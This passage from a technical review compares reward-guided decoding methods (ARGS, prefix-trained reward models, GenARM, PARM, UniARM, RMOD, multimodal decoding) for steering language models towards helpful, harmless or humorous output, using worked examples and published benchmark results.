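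The steering results are more convincing. The method picks the best of several candidate blocks, with more candidates for early blocks than for late ones. On HH-RLHF prompts, with GPT-4.1 as judge, it beat the base model's answers more often than best-of-30 did at the same computing budget, by 1 to 12 percentage points across all eight base models.

These findings are easier to reconcile if comparing tokens requires a more accurate score than comparing blocks. Candidate blocks differ in many words, so even a rough score can separate a refusal from a set of instructions. When the candidates differ by only one token, the score has to reflect how the text is likely to continue after it. ARGS makes this harder comparison at every step, and any token it chooses wrongly stays in the text.

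### Giving prefixes the label of the whole answer

Rashid and colleagues propose training the reward model directly on prefixes. They assume that if one answer is preferred to another, its first i tokens are also preferred to the first i tokens of the other. This lets them apply the standard Bradley-Terry loss to the shortened pair without collecting new labels. They train on a random sample of the possible prefixes, using one and a half to two times as many prefixes as there are complete answers.

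Prefix scores can provide something close to what steering needs, even though the assumption seems false because a good answer can begin badly. The scores don't have to judge the prefixes themselves. Rashid and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the difference between two prefixes' scores gives the probability that an answer beginning with the first would beat an answer beginning with the second.

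In the bleach example, suppose judges choose between complete answers at the rates the Bradley-Terry model predicts. A "No" answer then beats a "Yes" answer 86% of the time on average, so training would score the opening "No" 1.83 points higher than "Yes". At lambda 1, the program would begin with "No" 86% of the time, close to the correct 88%.

The method has three weaknesses. First, Rashid and colleagues acknowledge that people find it hard to compare unfinished texts, so the inherited labels are hard to check. Second, the labels reflect how the answers in the dataset continued, but the base model may continue the same opening differently. Third, steering by prefix scores amounts to having a separate target distribution for each length of text, and their Theorem 3 shows that the next-token probabilities come from the ratio of two such targets. The generated text is therefore not a sample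 from the single distribution that reinforcement learning would aim at. Computing that distribution exactly would require a sum over every possible continuation.

Many pairs of answers begin with nearly the same words, so the labels on their short prefixes are almost random. With enough data, the contradictory labels cancel out, but a model trained on a small dataset of a few thousand comparisons can memorise them, as it can any wrong label.

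Rashid and colleagues found that training the reward model on prefixes raised scores on summaries of Reddit posts but made little difference on dialogue. They scored the outputs with a separate reward model for complete answers. On the summaries, greedy decoding averaged 1.57 with ARGS and 2.06 with the prefix-trained reward model. Sampling instead of taking the top token raised the latter to 2.36, about level with the 2.41 of a model trained by reinforcement learning. On HH-RLHF dialogue, the gain over ARGS, from −0.97 to −0.88, was well within the margin of error, and best-of-ten scored much higher, at 0.17.

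Xie and colleagues found that inherited labels on their own can make matters worse. They had GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 judge the shortened texts, and the inherited label matched these verdicts less than 45% of the time at 5 tokens and still less than 65% at 50 tokens. The rate below one half probably reflects ties, since the judges could call two openings identical.

Their own method, SP-PRM, filters the shortened pairs. A larger reward model trained on complete answers scores both prefixes, and SP-PRM discards the pair if the scores contradict the inherited label. The remaining pairs get more weight when the gap between their two scores is wider. A pair with a gap of 3 has more than three times the weight of one with a gap near zero.

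After this training, the models ranked HH-RLHF prefixes in line with the labels more than 55% of the time at 5 tokens and about 65% of the time at 50. The 50-token result was about 5 points better than that of the ordinary models. There was no clear gain over the ordinary models' 57% at 5 tokens, perhaps because there is little to learn from so short a prefix.

The effect on generated text was clearer, at least for blocks. The table shows how often GPT-4 rated a steered answer to an HH-RLHF prompt as at least as good as the base model's. The base models are instruction-tuned Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters.

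| Steering method | Ordinary reward model | Inherited labels | Inherited labels, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS, 3B | 56.3% | 46.0% | 57.0% |
| ARGS, 8B | 52.7% | 47.7% | 55.3% |
| 30-token blocks, 3B | 68.0% | 64.7% | 74.3% |
| 30-token blocks, 8B | 66.0% | 62.0% | 70.3% |

Reward models trained on unfiltered labels did worse than an ordinary reward model in every row. With one of them, ARGS produced a recipe for scrambled eggs that ended "Stir stir stir. Serve serve serve." These results conflict with Rashid and colleagues' success on summaries. The labels in HH-RLHF are already noisy, and cutting the answers short makes them noisier, which may partly explain the difference.

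The filter helps, even though it relies on prefix scores from a model trained on complete answers. Under Theorem 1, such scores can be arbitrary, but a larger model's scores are apparently informative enough to remove bad training pairs.

ARGS lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model solved 54.0% of them without steering and 45.5% with ARGS, while the 3-billion-parameter model solved 61.5% and 55.0%. Retraining the reward model with SP-PRM to score prefixes better raised accuracy with steering to 52.5% and 61.0%, still below the unsteered models. Best-of-16 with an ordinary reward model reached 63.5% and 70.5%.

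Nikulkov trains the reward model to predict its own final score at every token. The method adds two penalties to the usual loss, one for the difference between the score at each token and the final score, and one for jumps between neighbouring tokens' scores. The best prediction under the first penalty is the average final score, given the text so far. For the Llama 3.1 8B reward model, accuracy halfway through an answer rose from 51% to 85%, while accuracy on complete answers stayed at about 92.5%. Small models gained much less, with one 1.7-billion-parameter model rising from 52% to 58%.

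### GenARM's autoregressive reward model

Xu and colleagues changed the form of the reward instead of the training data. Their autoregressive reward model is a language model, and the reward of an answer is the logarithm of the probability this model gives it, which is a sum over tokens:

reward(answer) = log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + … + log p(last token),

where each p is the reward model's probability for that token given the prompt and the preceding tokens.

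The training data are ordinary comparisons of complete answers. The loss on each is

−log σ( c × [reward(preferred answer) − reward(rejected answer)] ),

where σ is the logistic function and c is a fixed positive constant. This is the Bradley-Terry loss with a different formula for the reward. Nobody has to label a prefix, by inheritance or otherwise.

The exponential of a log-probability is a probability, so the steering formula becomes a multiplication. At each step,

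steered probability of a token ∝ base probability × (reward model's probability)^(1/beta).

One run of each model scores the entire vocabulary, so the program doesn't need to restrict its choice to ten candidates. With several preferences, it multiplies in one such factor for each.

Xu and colleagues prove that every ordinary reward function is equivalent to exactly one autoregressive reward function. Given any reward function r, assign each complete answer a probability of exp(r) divided by the sum of exp(r) over all answers. The logarithm of that probability is the autoregressive reward, and it equals r minus the logarithm of the sum. The subtracted term depends only on the prompt, so it changes neither the predicted preferences nor the aligned distribution.

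In the bleach example, the four answers have rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and their exponentials add up to 31.2. The corresponding probabilities are 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%, with logarithms of −0.44, −1.44, −2.44 and −3.44. Each logarithm is 3.44 below the original reward, so the differences between answers are unchanged. The openings now have scores too. The probability of "No" must be the sum of the probabilities of the answers that begin with it, which is 88%, and "Yes" gets the remaining 12%. Multiplying these into the base model's 50–50 split at beta 1 gives "No" 88% of the time, which is the correct rate.

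Theorem 1 does not apply to GenARM because GenARM's scores come from probabilities. An ordinary reward model can give the prefix "No" any score, but the probability of a prefix must equal the sum of the probabilities of all complete answers that begin with it.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem is about which rewards a model can represent, and doesn't guarantee that training will find the right one. A dataset contains only two of the vast number of possible answers to each prompt, and the loss depends only on the difference between their log-probabilities. Log-probabilities of −40 and −41 give the same loss as −60 and −61, but in the second case more probability has gone to answers that no one has compared, which may steer the base model towards some of them. With only a few thousand comparisons, how the model scores those answers depends largely on its pretraining. Wrong labels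 are as damaging as before, since an expressive model can represent a labeller's mistakes as easily as their preferences.

The decoding rule is also an approximation. Suppose that after "No" the base model writes the terse "No, don't" 90% of the time, and everything else in the example stays the same. The aligned distribution should then begin with "No" 82% of the time, because "No" now tends to lead to the less useful refusal, but GenARM's rule still gives 88%. The reward model's probability for an opening depends on how the reward model would continue it, and the rule doesn't correct for how the base model would continue it. A different autoregressive reward model would make the rule exact for this base model, but minimizing GenARM's training loss doesn't produce that model.

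There is evidence that GenARM's form of reward lowers accuracy on complete answers. Nikulkov also trained reward models by a closely related method, ImplicitPRM, in which the reward is the difference between the log-probabilities of a trained language model and an untrained one. On complete answers, these models were 6 to 11 points less accurate than ordinary reward models with the same backbone and data. Halfway through an answer, they were 74% to 80% accurate, compared with 48% to 60% for the ordinary models. GenARM does not subtract an untrained model's log-probabilities, so the figures may not carry over exactly, but they suggest that a log-probability reward works well for steering token by token and poorly for choosing among finished answers. On half-finished text, ImplicitPRM beat Nikulkov's own method by 10 and 18 points in the two smallest models but trailed it by 9 and 11 points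 in the two largest.

### Results with one preference

Xu and colleagues tested GenARM with the same fine-tuned LLaMA-7B base model, dataset and ordinary reward model as ARGS. They trained GenARM's autoregressive reward model from the base model with LoRA, in one pass over HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the methods' answers to 300 prompts, with each answer limited to 128 tokens. Besides ARGS and DPO, the comparison included two methods that use ordinary reward models. Transfer-Q extends each of ten candidate tokens by 20 more tokens before scoring it, and CARDS generates short segments and rejects those with low scores.

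| Comparison | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenARM against ARGS | 65.3% | 8.2% | 26.4% |
| GenARM against Transfer-Q | 66.2% | 5.9% | 27.9% |
| GenARM against CARDS | 54.7% | 5.2% | 40.1% |
| GenARM against DPO | 48.0% | 6.9% | 45.1% |
| ARGS against DPO | 24.4% | 4.9% | 70.7% |

Xu and colleagues give error margins of about half a point or less. These are too small to include the variation between sets of prompts, which is about 3 points for 300 prompts. GenARM's lead over ARGS is far larger than that, but its lead over DPO is not, and the researchers describe GenARM and DPO as matched.

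GenARM's lead over ARGS may come partly from favouring fluent text, rather than entirely from modelling preferences better. Its reward model starts as a copy of the base model, so before any training, multiplying their probabilities would square the base probabilities, which favours likely tokens. A reward model that is also a competent language model therefore favours fluent text in a way that an ordinary reward model does not. Steering with an untrained copy would show how much this contributes.

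GenARM took 7.3 seconds to generate 128 tokens on one GPU, and ARGS took 7.7. CARDS took 87 seconds and Transfer-Q took 131. Training the autoregressive reward model took 12,162 seconds, compared with 11,722 for an ordinary reward model of the same size. DPO fine-tunes a 7-billion-parameter model on the same comparisons, and afterwards only that model has to run. For a base model of this size, GenARM doesn't obviously save training time, and it has to run two models to generate text. Its advantage is that the reward model can be reused with other base models, particularly larger ones.

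To test this, Xu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on UltraFeedback and used it to guide Tulu 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. An automatic judge compared each system's answers to the 805 prompts in AlpacaEval 2 with those of the unguided 7-billion-parameter model. GenARM did better than DPO at 7 billion parameters and almost as well at 13 billion. At 70 billion, it achieved more than 70% of the improvement that DPO gets by training the large model itself.

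On these longer answers, ARGS produced gibberish at lambda 1.5, the setting from the original paper, so Xu and colleagues had to lower lambda to 0.4. Even then, its answers often degenerated as they got longer. An error in a prefix score affects the choice of one token, but every later token depends on that choice, so a method that works for 128 tokens may fail over several hundred.

The comparison with best-of-16 is less clear. GenARM won head to head at all three model sizes. But when each method was compared with GPT-4 instead, and the scores were corrected for answer length, best-of-16 scored higher than GenARM and even the 70-billion-parameter DPO model. Xu and colleagues attribute this to best-of-16's short answers, which the correction favors when the opponent's answers are long. Without the correction, GenARM was ahead again.

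## Separate or shared reward models for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour

GenARM uses a separate reward model for each preference category. PARM and its successor, UniARM, use one shared model that takes the user's preference weights as an input. *UniARM* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the Xie and colleagues behind SP-PRM) compares all three methods on two tasks. One task balances helpfulness against harmlessness, and the other adds humour.

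### Where the weights enter

With two categories and a preference vector (alpha1, alpha2), GenARM chooses each token by the rule

steered probability ∝ base probability × (helpfulness model's probability)^(alpha1/beta) × (harmlessness model's probability)^(alpha2/beta).

Training does not use the preference vector. For each category, the program draws batches of comparisons labelled for that category, computes the usual autoregressive reward model loss, and updates that category's LoRA matrices.

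PARM puts a small square matrix, W, between LoRA's two thin matrices, B and A, so the correction becomes B W(alpha) A. Part of W depends on alpha, the user's vector of preference weights. In the experiments of Lin and colleagues, B has eight columns and A has eight rows. Four columns of B and four rows of A surround a 4-by-4 matrix that is the same for every user. The other four of each surround a 4-by-4 matrix that a linear layer computes from the preference weights. In effect, for a user with weights (0.3, 0.7), this second matrix is 0.3 times a helpfulness matrix plus 0.7 times a harmlessness matrix.

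Each training step of PARM goes as follows:

1. The program draws a random preference vector, such as (0.3, 0.7).
2. It computes W(alpha), which fixes all the reward model's parameters for that vector.
3. It draws a batch of comparisons for each category and computes the loss on each batch.
4. It multiplies each loss by the category's weight, adds the results, and adjusts A, B, the fixed middle matrix and the linear layer.

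Over many steps, training covers the whole range of weights. When a user supplies a vector of weights, the program computes the parameters once and then runs one reward model, as in single-preference GenARM.

Lin and colleagues prove that, for given B and A of rank r, the corrections B W A span a space of r² dimensions, whereas the terms of ordinary LoRA span only r. They conclude that their form is more expressive, but for any one preference vector it is only as expressive as ordinary LoRA, because multiplying W into B gives an ordinary LoRA correction of the same rank. The benefit of W is that changing this small matrix is enough to vary the correction from one preference vector to the next.

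UniARM describes each category in a sentence, such as "The response should be cheerful and amusing" for humour. The reward model's embedding layer turns each sentence into a vector, and UniARM averages these vectors using the user's weights. Small low-rank matrices convert the average into one multiplier and one offset for each feature a layer produces. The layer computes its features with a shared low-rank correction, then scales each one by one plus its multiplier and adds its offset. A feature of 2.0 with a multiplier of −0.5 and an offset of 0.3 becomes 2.0 × (1 − 0.5) + 0.3 = 1.3.

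PARM's preference-dependent part extracts its own features from the text. Xie and colleagues argue that these get entangled with the shared features, so changing the weights has erratic effects. UniARM's preference-dependent part therefore extracts no features from the text and can only strengthen, weaken or shift those the shared part extracts.

UniARM's training loop follows the same four steps and adds a "global" loss, computed on another batch of answer pairs. Existing reward models score both answers in every category, the program combines each answer's scores using the sampled weights, and the answer with the higher total becomes the preferred one. The global loss has a weight of 0.5 in the two-category task and 0.2 in the three-category task.

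### What each design costs

For a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix, B and A together have 65,536 trainable parameters in all three designs. With two categories, the small matrices in PARM and UniARM add only 48. Across a whole 7-billion-parameter model, either shared design has 6.29 million trainable parameters, and three GenARM models have 18.87 million. Storage matters little because both totals are tiny compared with the backbone, and the three GenARM models could share one frozen copy of it.

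Running time matters more. Lin and colleagues guided a 7-billion-parameter base model with 1.1-billion-parameter reward models for three categories. Generating 512 tokens took 48.4 seconds with GenARM and 39.0 with PARM, 19% less. They describe PARM as k times faster for k categories, but that can be true only of the reward model's share of the work, because the base model has to run either way. Xie and colleagues used 7-billion-parameter reward models with a 13-billion-parameter base model, and PARM cut the time to generate 128 tokens by 53%, from 18.6 seconds to 8.7. UniARM took the same time as PARM, because the program can merge UniARM's multipliers and offsets into the weights before generation starts.

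Training one shared reward model isn't necessarily faster than training separate ones. On the two-category task, each GenARM model trained for one pass over the data, while PARM and UniARM trained for two. Each step of shared training computes a loss for every category, so training PARM took about twice as much computation as training both GenARM models.

### The data and the two measures

The two-category task uses PKU-SafeRLHF-10K, a set of prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. Each prompt has two answers, with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. Both teams used 8,000 comparisons for training, 500 for validation and 1,500 for testing. For the three-category task, they drew 10,000 training dialogues from the 160,000 in HH-RLHF, plus 1,000 each for validation and testing.

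To evaluate a method, the researchers generate answers to the test prompts at many preference vectors. With two categories, they use eleven vectors, from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1. Publicly available reward models, used as oracles, score every answer in each category. Averaging these scores over the prompts gives one point per preference vector, such as a helpfulness of 3 and a harmlessness of 3.

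Hypervolume measures how good the available compromises are. With two categories it is the area of the region in which every point is matched or beaten, in both categories, by at least one of the method's points. A fixed reference point marks the region's lower corner. With three categories it is a volume. Mean inner product measures whether users get the compromise they asked for. The program multiplies each score by its weight, adds the results, and averages over the preference vectors, so the measure is simply the average combined reward. These two invented systems show the difference:

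| Weights (helpfulness, harmlessness) | Scores of system 1 | Scores of system 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (4, 1) | (1, 4) |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (3, 3) | (3, 3) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 4) | (4, 1) |

With the reference point at (0, 0), the points cover rectangles of 4 × 1, 3 × 3 and 1 × 4, whose union has an area of 11. Both systems produce the same three points, so both have a hypervolume of 11. System 1's inner products are 4, 3 and 4, with a mean of 3.67. System 2's are 1, 3 and 1, with a lower mean of 1.67 because the system gives users the opposite of what they want.

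Both measures depend on the oracles' arbitrary scales. Adding 10 to every harmlessness score would raise the mean inner product by 5 even if the text stayed the same. In the sample answers that Xie and colleagues print, harmlessness scores range from −44 to 19 and helpfulness scores from −6 to 14, so at equal weights the combined reward mostly reflects harmlessness.

### Results with two categories

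The table shows the results Lin and colleagues published in 2025 and the 2026 rerun by Xie and colleagues, with Alpaca-7B as the base model. Rewarded soups and MOD are older methods that fine-tune one copy of the base model per category. Rewarded soups averages the copies' parameters, and MOD combines their next-token predictions.

| Method | Hypervolume, 2025 | Hypervolume, 2026 | Inner product, 2025 | Inner product, 2026 |
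|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 69.79 | 68.54 | 1.40 | 1.61 |
| MOD | 89.96 | 88.73 | 2.15 | 2.36 |
| GenARM | 99.34 | 97.68 | 0.80 | 1.78 |
| PARM | 113.38 | 108.95 | 2.59 | 2.75 |
| UniARM | – | 129.16 | – | 3.58 |

The methods rank the same by hypervolume in both runs, and no hypervolume changed by more than about 4%. But GenARM's inner product more than doubled, while those of the other three methods rose by about 0.2. This reduced PARM's lead over GenARM on inner product from 1.79 to 0.97. Lin and colleagues describe the original lead as a 223.8% improvement, and the same calculation on the rerun gives 54%. Percentages of a reward mean little, but the 0.82 drop in PARM's lead is a problem because it is almost as large as the lead that remains and about equal to UniARM's 0.83 lead over PARM.

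The published training settings for GenARM are identical in the two runs. The limit on answer length fell from 1,024 tokens to 512, and the training labels may have changed, but both differences should have affected PARM too. Chance variation between training runs is another possible cause, and neither team reports repeated runs. GenARM's 2025 score looks like an outlier because it combined the second-best hypervolume with by far the worst inner product. That can happen when a method produces good compromises at some weights and poor ones at others. Lin and colleagues saw GenARM's points bunch together, leaving gaps.

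In a third comparison, *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* reports the reverse ranking, with a hypervolume of 110.66 for GenARM and 102.64 for PARM. Their inner products were almost equal, at 0.506 and 0.502. The researchers used the same dataset and base model but different decoding settings and preference vectors, so only the ranking can be compared with the table. When the reward models guided Alpaca-65B, GenARM's lead in hypervolume grew, with 262.23 against PARM's 221.96.

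That paper's own method, CAGE, treats each category as a player in a game. Each player offers an incentive for every candidate token, up to its weighted reward, and CAGE looks for a set of offers that no player would gain by changing. On the 7-billion-parameter base model, CAGE did clearly better with separate reward models, reaching a hypervolume of 261.26, than with a single shared reward model of PARM's design, which reached 176.60. This comparison comes closest to testing separate against shared models under one rule for combining them.

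All three teams were promoting their own methods, and researchers seldom tune a baseline as much as their own method. PARM's advantage over GenARM appears in two sets of experiments but not in a third, so it probably depends on the settings. The evidence for UniARM's advantage over PARM comes from only one team.

### A larger base model, a third category and the ablations

Lin and colleagues and Xie and colleagues also used their 7-billion-parameter reward models to guide Alpaca-65B:

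| Method | Hypervolume, 2025 | Hypervolume, 2026 | Inner product, 2025 | Inner product, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenARM | 114.76 | 111.72 | 1.81 | 1.99 |
| PARM | 121.73 | 120.85 | 3.46 | 3.52 |
| UniARM | – | 131.81 | – | 3.76 |

The two runs agree well here, with PARM leading GenARM on inner product by 1.65 in one and 1.53 in the other. This is stronger evidence for PARM than the 7-billion-parameter results. The hypervolumes are closer together than before. UniARM's lead over PARM drops from 18.5% to 9.1% on hypervolume and from 0.83 to 0.24 on inner product. The choice between these two shared designs seems to matter less with a stronger base model.

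Adding humour produced the largest gap between separate and shared reward models in one experiment and a modest gap in the other. Lin and colleagues report hypervolumes of 44.38 for GenARM and 82.12 for PARM, and inner products of 0.93 and 1.42. Xie and colleagues, who used larger models and stronger steering (beta 0.1 instead of 1), report hypervolumes of 97.37 for GenARM, 119.16 for PARM and 125.62 for UniARM, and inner products of 1.07, 1.21 and 1.34.

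A volume exaggerates differences because it multiplies three lengths. If PARM's 85% gain in the first experiment were spread evenly over the categories, each length would be 23% greater. UniARM's 5.4% gain over PARM would correspond to less than 2% per category. The test also gives little evidence of how well the methods balance all three categories at once, because 30 of the 36 preference vectors give at least one category a weight of zero.

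Ablations, in which researchers remove or replace parts of a method, show where the gains come from. Lin and colleagues tried three versions of PARM with similar numbers of parameters on the two-category task:

| Version of PARM | Hypervolume | Inner product |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only rescale a few fixed directions (SVD-LoRA) | 101.81 | 1.62 |
| Preference-dependent part only | 104.42 | 2.38 |
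| Shared and preference-dependent parts | 113.38 | 2.59 |

Xie and colleagues did the same for UniARM:

| Version of UniARM | Hypervolume | Inner product |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling and shifting only, no global loss | 99.52 | 2.20 |
| Shared part added, no global loss | 123.53 | 3.23 |
| Shared part and global loss | 129.16 | 3.58 |

The shared part is valuable in both designs. UniARM depends on it heavily, as expected, because the rest of its adapter doesn't take the text as input. Scaling and shifting accounts for about 70% of UniARM's gain over PARM in hypervolume and nearly 60% in inner product, and the global loss accounts for the rest. That loss isn't specific to UniARM, so it might also improve PARM, but Xie and colleagues didn't try this.

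### Does separate training cause conflict?

Lin and colleagues attribute GenARM's weaker results to conflicts that arise when the program adds the rewards of separately trained models. For complete answers, this explanation is hard to accept. The user asked for a weighted sum of a helpfulness reward and a harmlessness reward. If each model has learned its reward correctly, adding the weighted rewards gives exactly that sum, whether or not the models were trained together. Helpfulness and harmlessness may conflict, but joint training can't remove that conflict because it is in the preferences themselves.

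A conflict can arise between tokens, however. Suppose the base model finds four answers equally likely, two beginning with "Sure" and two with "Instead", and the reward models assign these probabilities:

| Answer | Helpfulness model | Harmlessness model |
|---|---|---|
| "Sure", then dangerous instructions | 64% | 4% |
| "Sure", then an empty joke | 4% | 64% |
| "Instead", then one safe suggestion | 16% | 16% |
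| "Instead", then another safe suggestion | 16% | 16% |

At equal weights and beta 1, each answer's factor is the square root of the product of its two probabilities, which is 0.16 in every row. All four answers should therefore be equally likely, and half of them begin with "Sure". But GenARM combines the reward models one token at a time, and both give "Sure" a probability of 68%, so GenARM begins with it 68% of the time. Each model gives most of that probability to a different answer, so whichever answer follows "Sure" has a low probability under one of them. A single model trained on equal weights would give "Sure" a probability of 50% if it learned perfectly.

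This supports a narrower version of the argument, but PARM's training also introduces a distortion. Suppose 95% of judges find answer 1 more helpful than answer 2, a reward gap of 3, while only 27% find it more harmless, a gap of −1. At equal weights, the combined gap should be the average of the two, 1. But PARM's loss is a weighted average of the two categories' losses, so the prediction that minimises it is the average of the two percentages, 61%, which corresponds to a gap of only 0.45. The shared model therefore learns to average votes instead of rewards, which reduces the influence of strong preferences.

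The experiments don't establish that separate training is the cause either. SVD-LoRA is also a single model trained jointly on both categories, yet its hypervolume of 101.81 barely exceeds GenARM's 99.34, and its inner product of 1.62 is below GenARM's 1.78 in the rerun. Joint training alone is evidently not enough for a clear improvement over GenARM.

GenARM may also have steered too weakly in the later comparisons. Xu and colleagues had tuned its two models separately, setting the constant c in the loss to 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.01 for harmlessness, and let the harmlessness coefficient rise as high as 5. With those settings and GPT-4 as judge, GenARM achieved better trade-offs than rewarded soups and did about as well as reinforcement learning repeated for each set of weights. The later comparisons used a c of 0.01 for both models and no coefficient above 1. With c that small, the loss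 rewards very large gaps in log-probability, and a second pass over the data, which PARM had and GenARM did not, could widen them further. Unequal training can't fully explain PARM's lead, which was greatest in Lin and colleagues' three-category experiment, where all the methods had one pass.

The weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) allow a direct test of whether conflict between reward models explains PARM's advantage, because GenARM uses only one of its reward models at each setting. If the advantage is just as large there, it must have another cause. Neither paper tabulates results at these weights.

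Shared models can respond unevenly to the weights too. Xie and colleagues give example answers to a question about vandalising a classroom. As the weight on harmlessness rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the harmlessness score of PARM's answer rises from −36 to −6 and then to 16, while UniARM's rises from −16 to 6 and then to 9. UniARM's score also jumps by 20 points between weights of 0.3 and 0.4. Such questions often have no sensible intermediate answer for moderate weights to produce. When asked about committing insurance fraud without getting caught, a base model guided by PARM at equal weights recommended filing accurate claims to reduce the risk of being caught. Lin and colleagues cite this answer as one example of PARM managing the trade-off.

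### The oracles as teachers and examiners

Every hypervolume and inner product above is based on scores from oracle reward models. For the two-category task, the team that built the training dataset also produced the oracles, so the scores may reflect its labellers' habits. Neither Lin and colleagues nor Xie and colleagues had people compare the outputs.

In UniARM, the same oracle reward models label the training data and grade the guided text. Xie and colleagues score each pair of answers with the oracle for a category and label the higher-scoring answer as preferred. The three-category task needs some such step because HH-RLHF has only one label per pair and none for humour. But if the humour oracle gives higher scores to text with exclamation marks, whether or not it is funny, a reward model that learns this error will score better in the evaluation than one that learns what people find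 funny. A high score shows that the new reward model has copied the oracles well and can guide the base model towards text that they score highly.

Oracle labels are also less noisy than human ones, and so easier to learn from, because an oracle always labels the same pair the same way. The results may therefore overstate what a reward model could learn from 8,000 or 10,000 human comparisons.

The global loss depends even more on the oracles. If a person says that answer 1 is more helpful and answer 2 is more harmless, those two labels don't determine which answer is better at weights of (0.4, 0.6). That requires numerical scores for both preferences, which Xie and colleagues take from the oracles. A developer with only human comparisons would have to train ordinary reward models first, collect ratings of preference strength, or leave out the global loss. If the developer leaves it out, the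 relevant figures are the ablation's 123.53 and 3.23.

### Choosing the weights for the worst case

All three designs require the user to supply the weights. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, propose an algorithm, RMOD, for cases where the weights are unknown. RMOD uses a separate value function for each category to predict an unfinished answer's final reward, in the same way as the prefix scorer of Mudgal and colleagues. Son and colleagues train each function by sampling several answers to each prompt from the base model, scoring the finished answers with an existing reward model, and fitting the function's estimate at each point in an answer to that answer's final score.

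RMOD then generates text in blocks, typically of 16 tokens:

1. The base model writes 16 candidate blocks.
2. Each value function scores every candidate.
3. Starting from equal weights, the program adjusts the weights to make the best achievable combined value as low as possible.
4. It keeps the candidate with the highest value under those weights and moves on to the next block.

Suppose one candidate has a value of 6 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, and the only other candidate has a value of 3 for both. Equal weights give them 3.5 and 3, so an ordinary method keeps the first. Putting all the weight on harmlessness gives them 1 and 3, so RMOD keeps the second. RMOD searches for the weights using a smooth version of the best achievable value, with a parameter lambda. A large lambda concentrates the weights on the category with the lowest value, while a small one keeps them nearly equal.

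Son and colleagues tested RMOD on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. An answer won if the lower of its helpfulness and harmlessness scores exceeded the lower score of the unguided model's answer. When scored by the reward models behind the value functions, RMOD beat other ways of using the same value functions by up to 20%. With GPT-4o as judge, it won 59.1% of the time, compared with 57.6% for equal weights. This 1.5-point difference is about one standard error on the 1,024 test prompts. Most of RMOD's advantage therefore seems to appear only when the reward models that guided the text also score it. Shared oracles create the same weakness for UniARM.

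Finding the weights adds little time. RMOD took 3.28 seconds per 100 tokens, compared with 3.14 for block-by-block decoding with fixed weights. Most of that time goes to generating 16 candidates for each block, since the unguided model needs only 0.32 seconds. Son and colleagues also fine-tuned the base model on RMOD's answers, which gave a win rate of 57.9% at the unguided model's speed but required retraining the base model.

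The "worst" category is meaningful only if the rewards share a scale and a zero point. Otherwise, a reward model that happens to give low scores will get the weight even when its category is doing well. On HH-RLHF the weight went to harmlessness, but the scores alone can't show whether harmlessness was the bigger problem.

RMOD needs a separate value for each category before it can choose the weights. A shared model like PARM would have to run once per category, with all the weight on that category, to provide these values, and it would lose its time saving. Many preferences remain hard to reconcile even with separate models. When Son and colleagues increased the number of categories to ten, the reward in the worst category fell with both RMOD and equal weights, but it stayed higher with RMOD.

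## Two separately built rewards for describing images

PARM and UniARM need labelled comparisons for every preference category. Some preferences can instead be computed, and guided decoding can combine a computed reward with a trained one. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (Mañas, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025) does this for language models that describe images. These models often mention objects that are not in the picture, an error called hallucination, and they also leave out objects that are in it.

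Users differ over whether mistakes or missing details are worse in a description. A person with impaired vision may need a description to be accurate, while someone generating captions as training data may accept mistakes in return for detail. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) cites a study in which some visually impaired people preferred correctness and others coverage. Multimodal reward-guided decoding (MRGD), the method of Mañas and colleagues, therefore has one reward for avoiding hallucinations and another for completeness, and the user sets the balance for each request.

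### The hallucination reward

The hallucination reward is a trained model. It adds the usual linear head to PaliGemma, a 3-billion-parameter model that takes both an image and text. Each training comparison consists of an image, an instruction and two responses, and the label favours the response without hallucinations.

The pairs come from four public datasets. LLaVA-RLHF supplies 9,400 pairs in which people ranked whole answers. RLHF-V supplies 5,700 in which people corrected the hallucinated parts of an answer. *RLHF-V* (2023) reports that 200 such corrections reduced a model's hallucinations about as much as 2,000 whole-answer rankings. POVID, the dataset from *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning* (2024), supplies 17,000 pairs with synthetic rejected answers. GPT-4V inserted plausible errors into correct answers, and a model made other errors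 when given distorted images. SugarCrepe, a benchmark that pairs correct captions with subtly altered ones, supplies the remaining 7,500.

Mañas and colleagues held out a fifth of each dataset and trained with LoRA on about 30,600 pairs in a single pass. Each batch drew about equally from the four datasets, so the largest didn't dominate. Training took nine minutes on eight H100 GPUs.

The loss adds two terms to the usual Bradley-Terry loss:

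−log σ(r⁺ − r⁻) + (r⁺ − 1)² + (r⁻)²,

where r⁺ is the score of the preferred response and r⁻ that of the rejected one. The squared terms pull the preferred score towards 1 and the rejected score towards 0, which gives the reward a fixed zero and a fixed scale. For a single pair, the total loss is lowest at scores of about 1.11 and −0.11, so the range is only approximately 0 to 1. This makes the score easier to add to a second reward.

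The model correctly ranked 82.05% of the held-out pairs and 67.68% of 5,000 pairs from VLFeedback, a dataset it had not been trained on. VLFeedback's labels come from an AI and may reflect qualities other than accuracy, which could explain part of the drop. The model may also have learned to recognise the artificial errors in its training data.

When Mañas and colleagues added RLAIF-V, a dataset of 83,000 pairs, to the training data, the share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated rose from 5.3% to 7.8% on one benchmark and from 4.4% to 6.3% on another. They also say that removing POVID was harmful, but they tested this only after adding RLAIF-V, and removing it made results slightly worse on one benchmark and better on the other.

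### The completeness reward

The second reward estimates the share of the objects in the image that the description mentions. A program computes it in four steps:

1. An object detector, OWLv2, lists the objects in the image.
2. A part-of-speech tagger picks out the objects named in the description.
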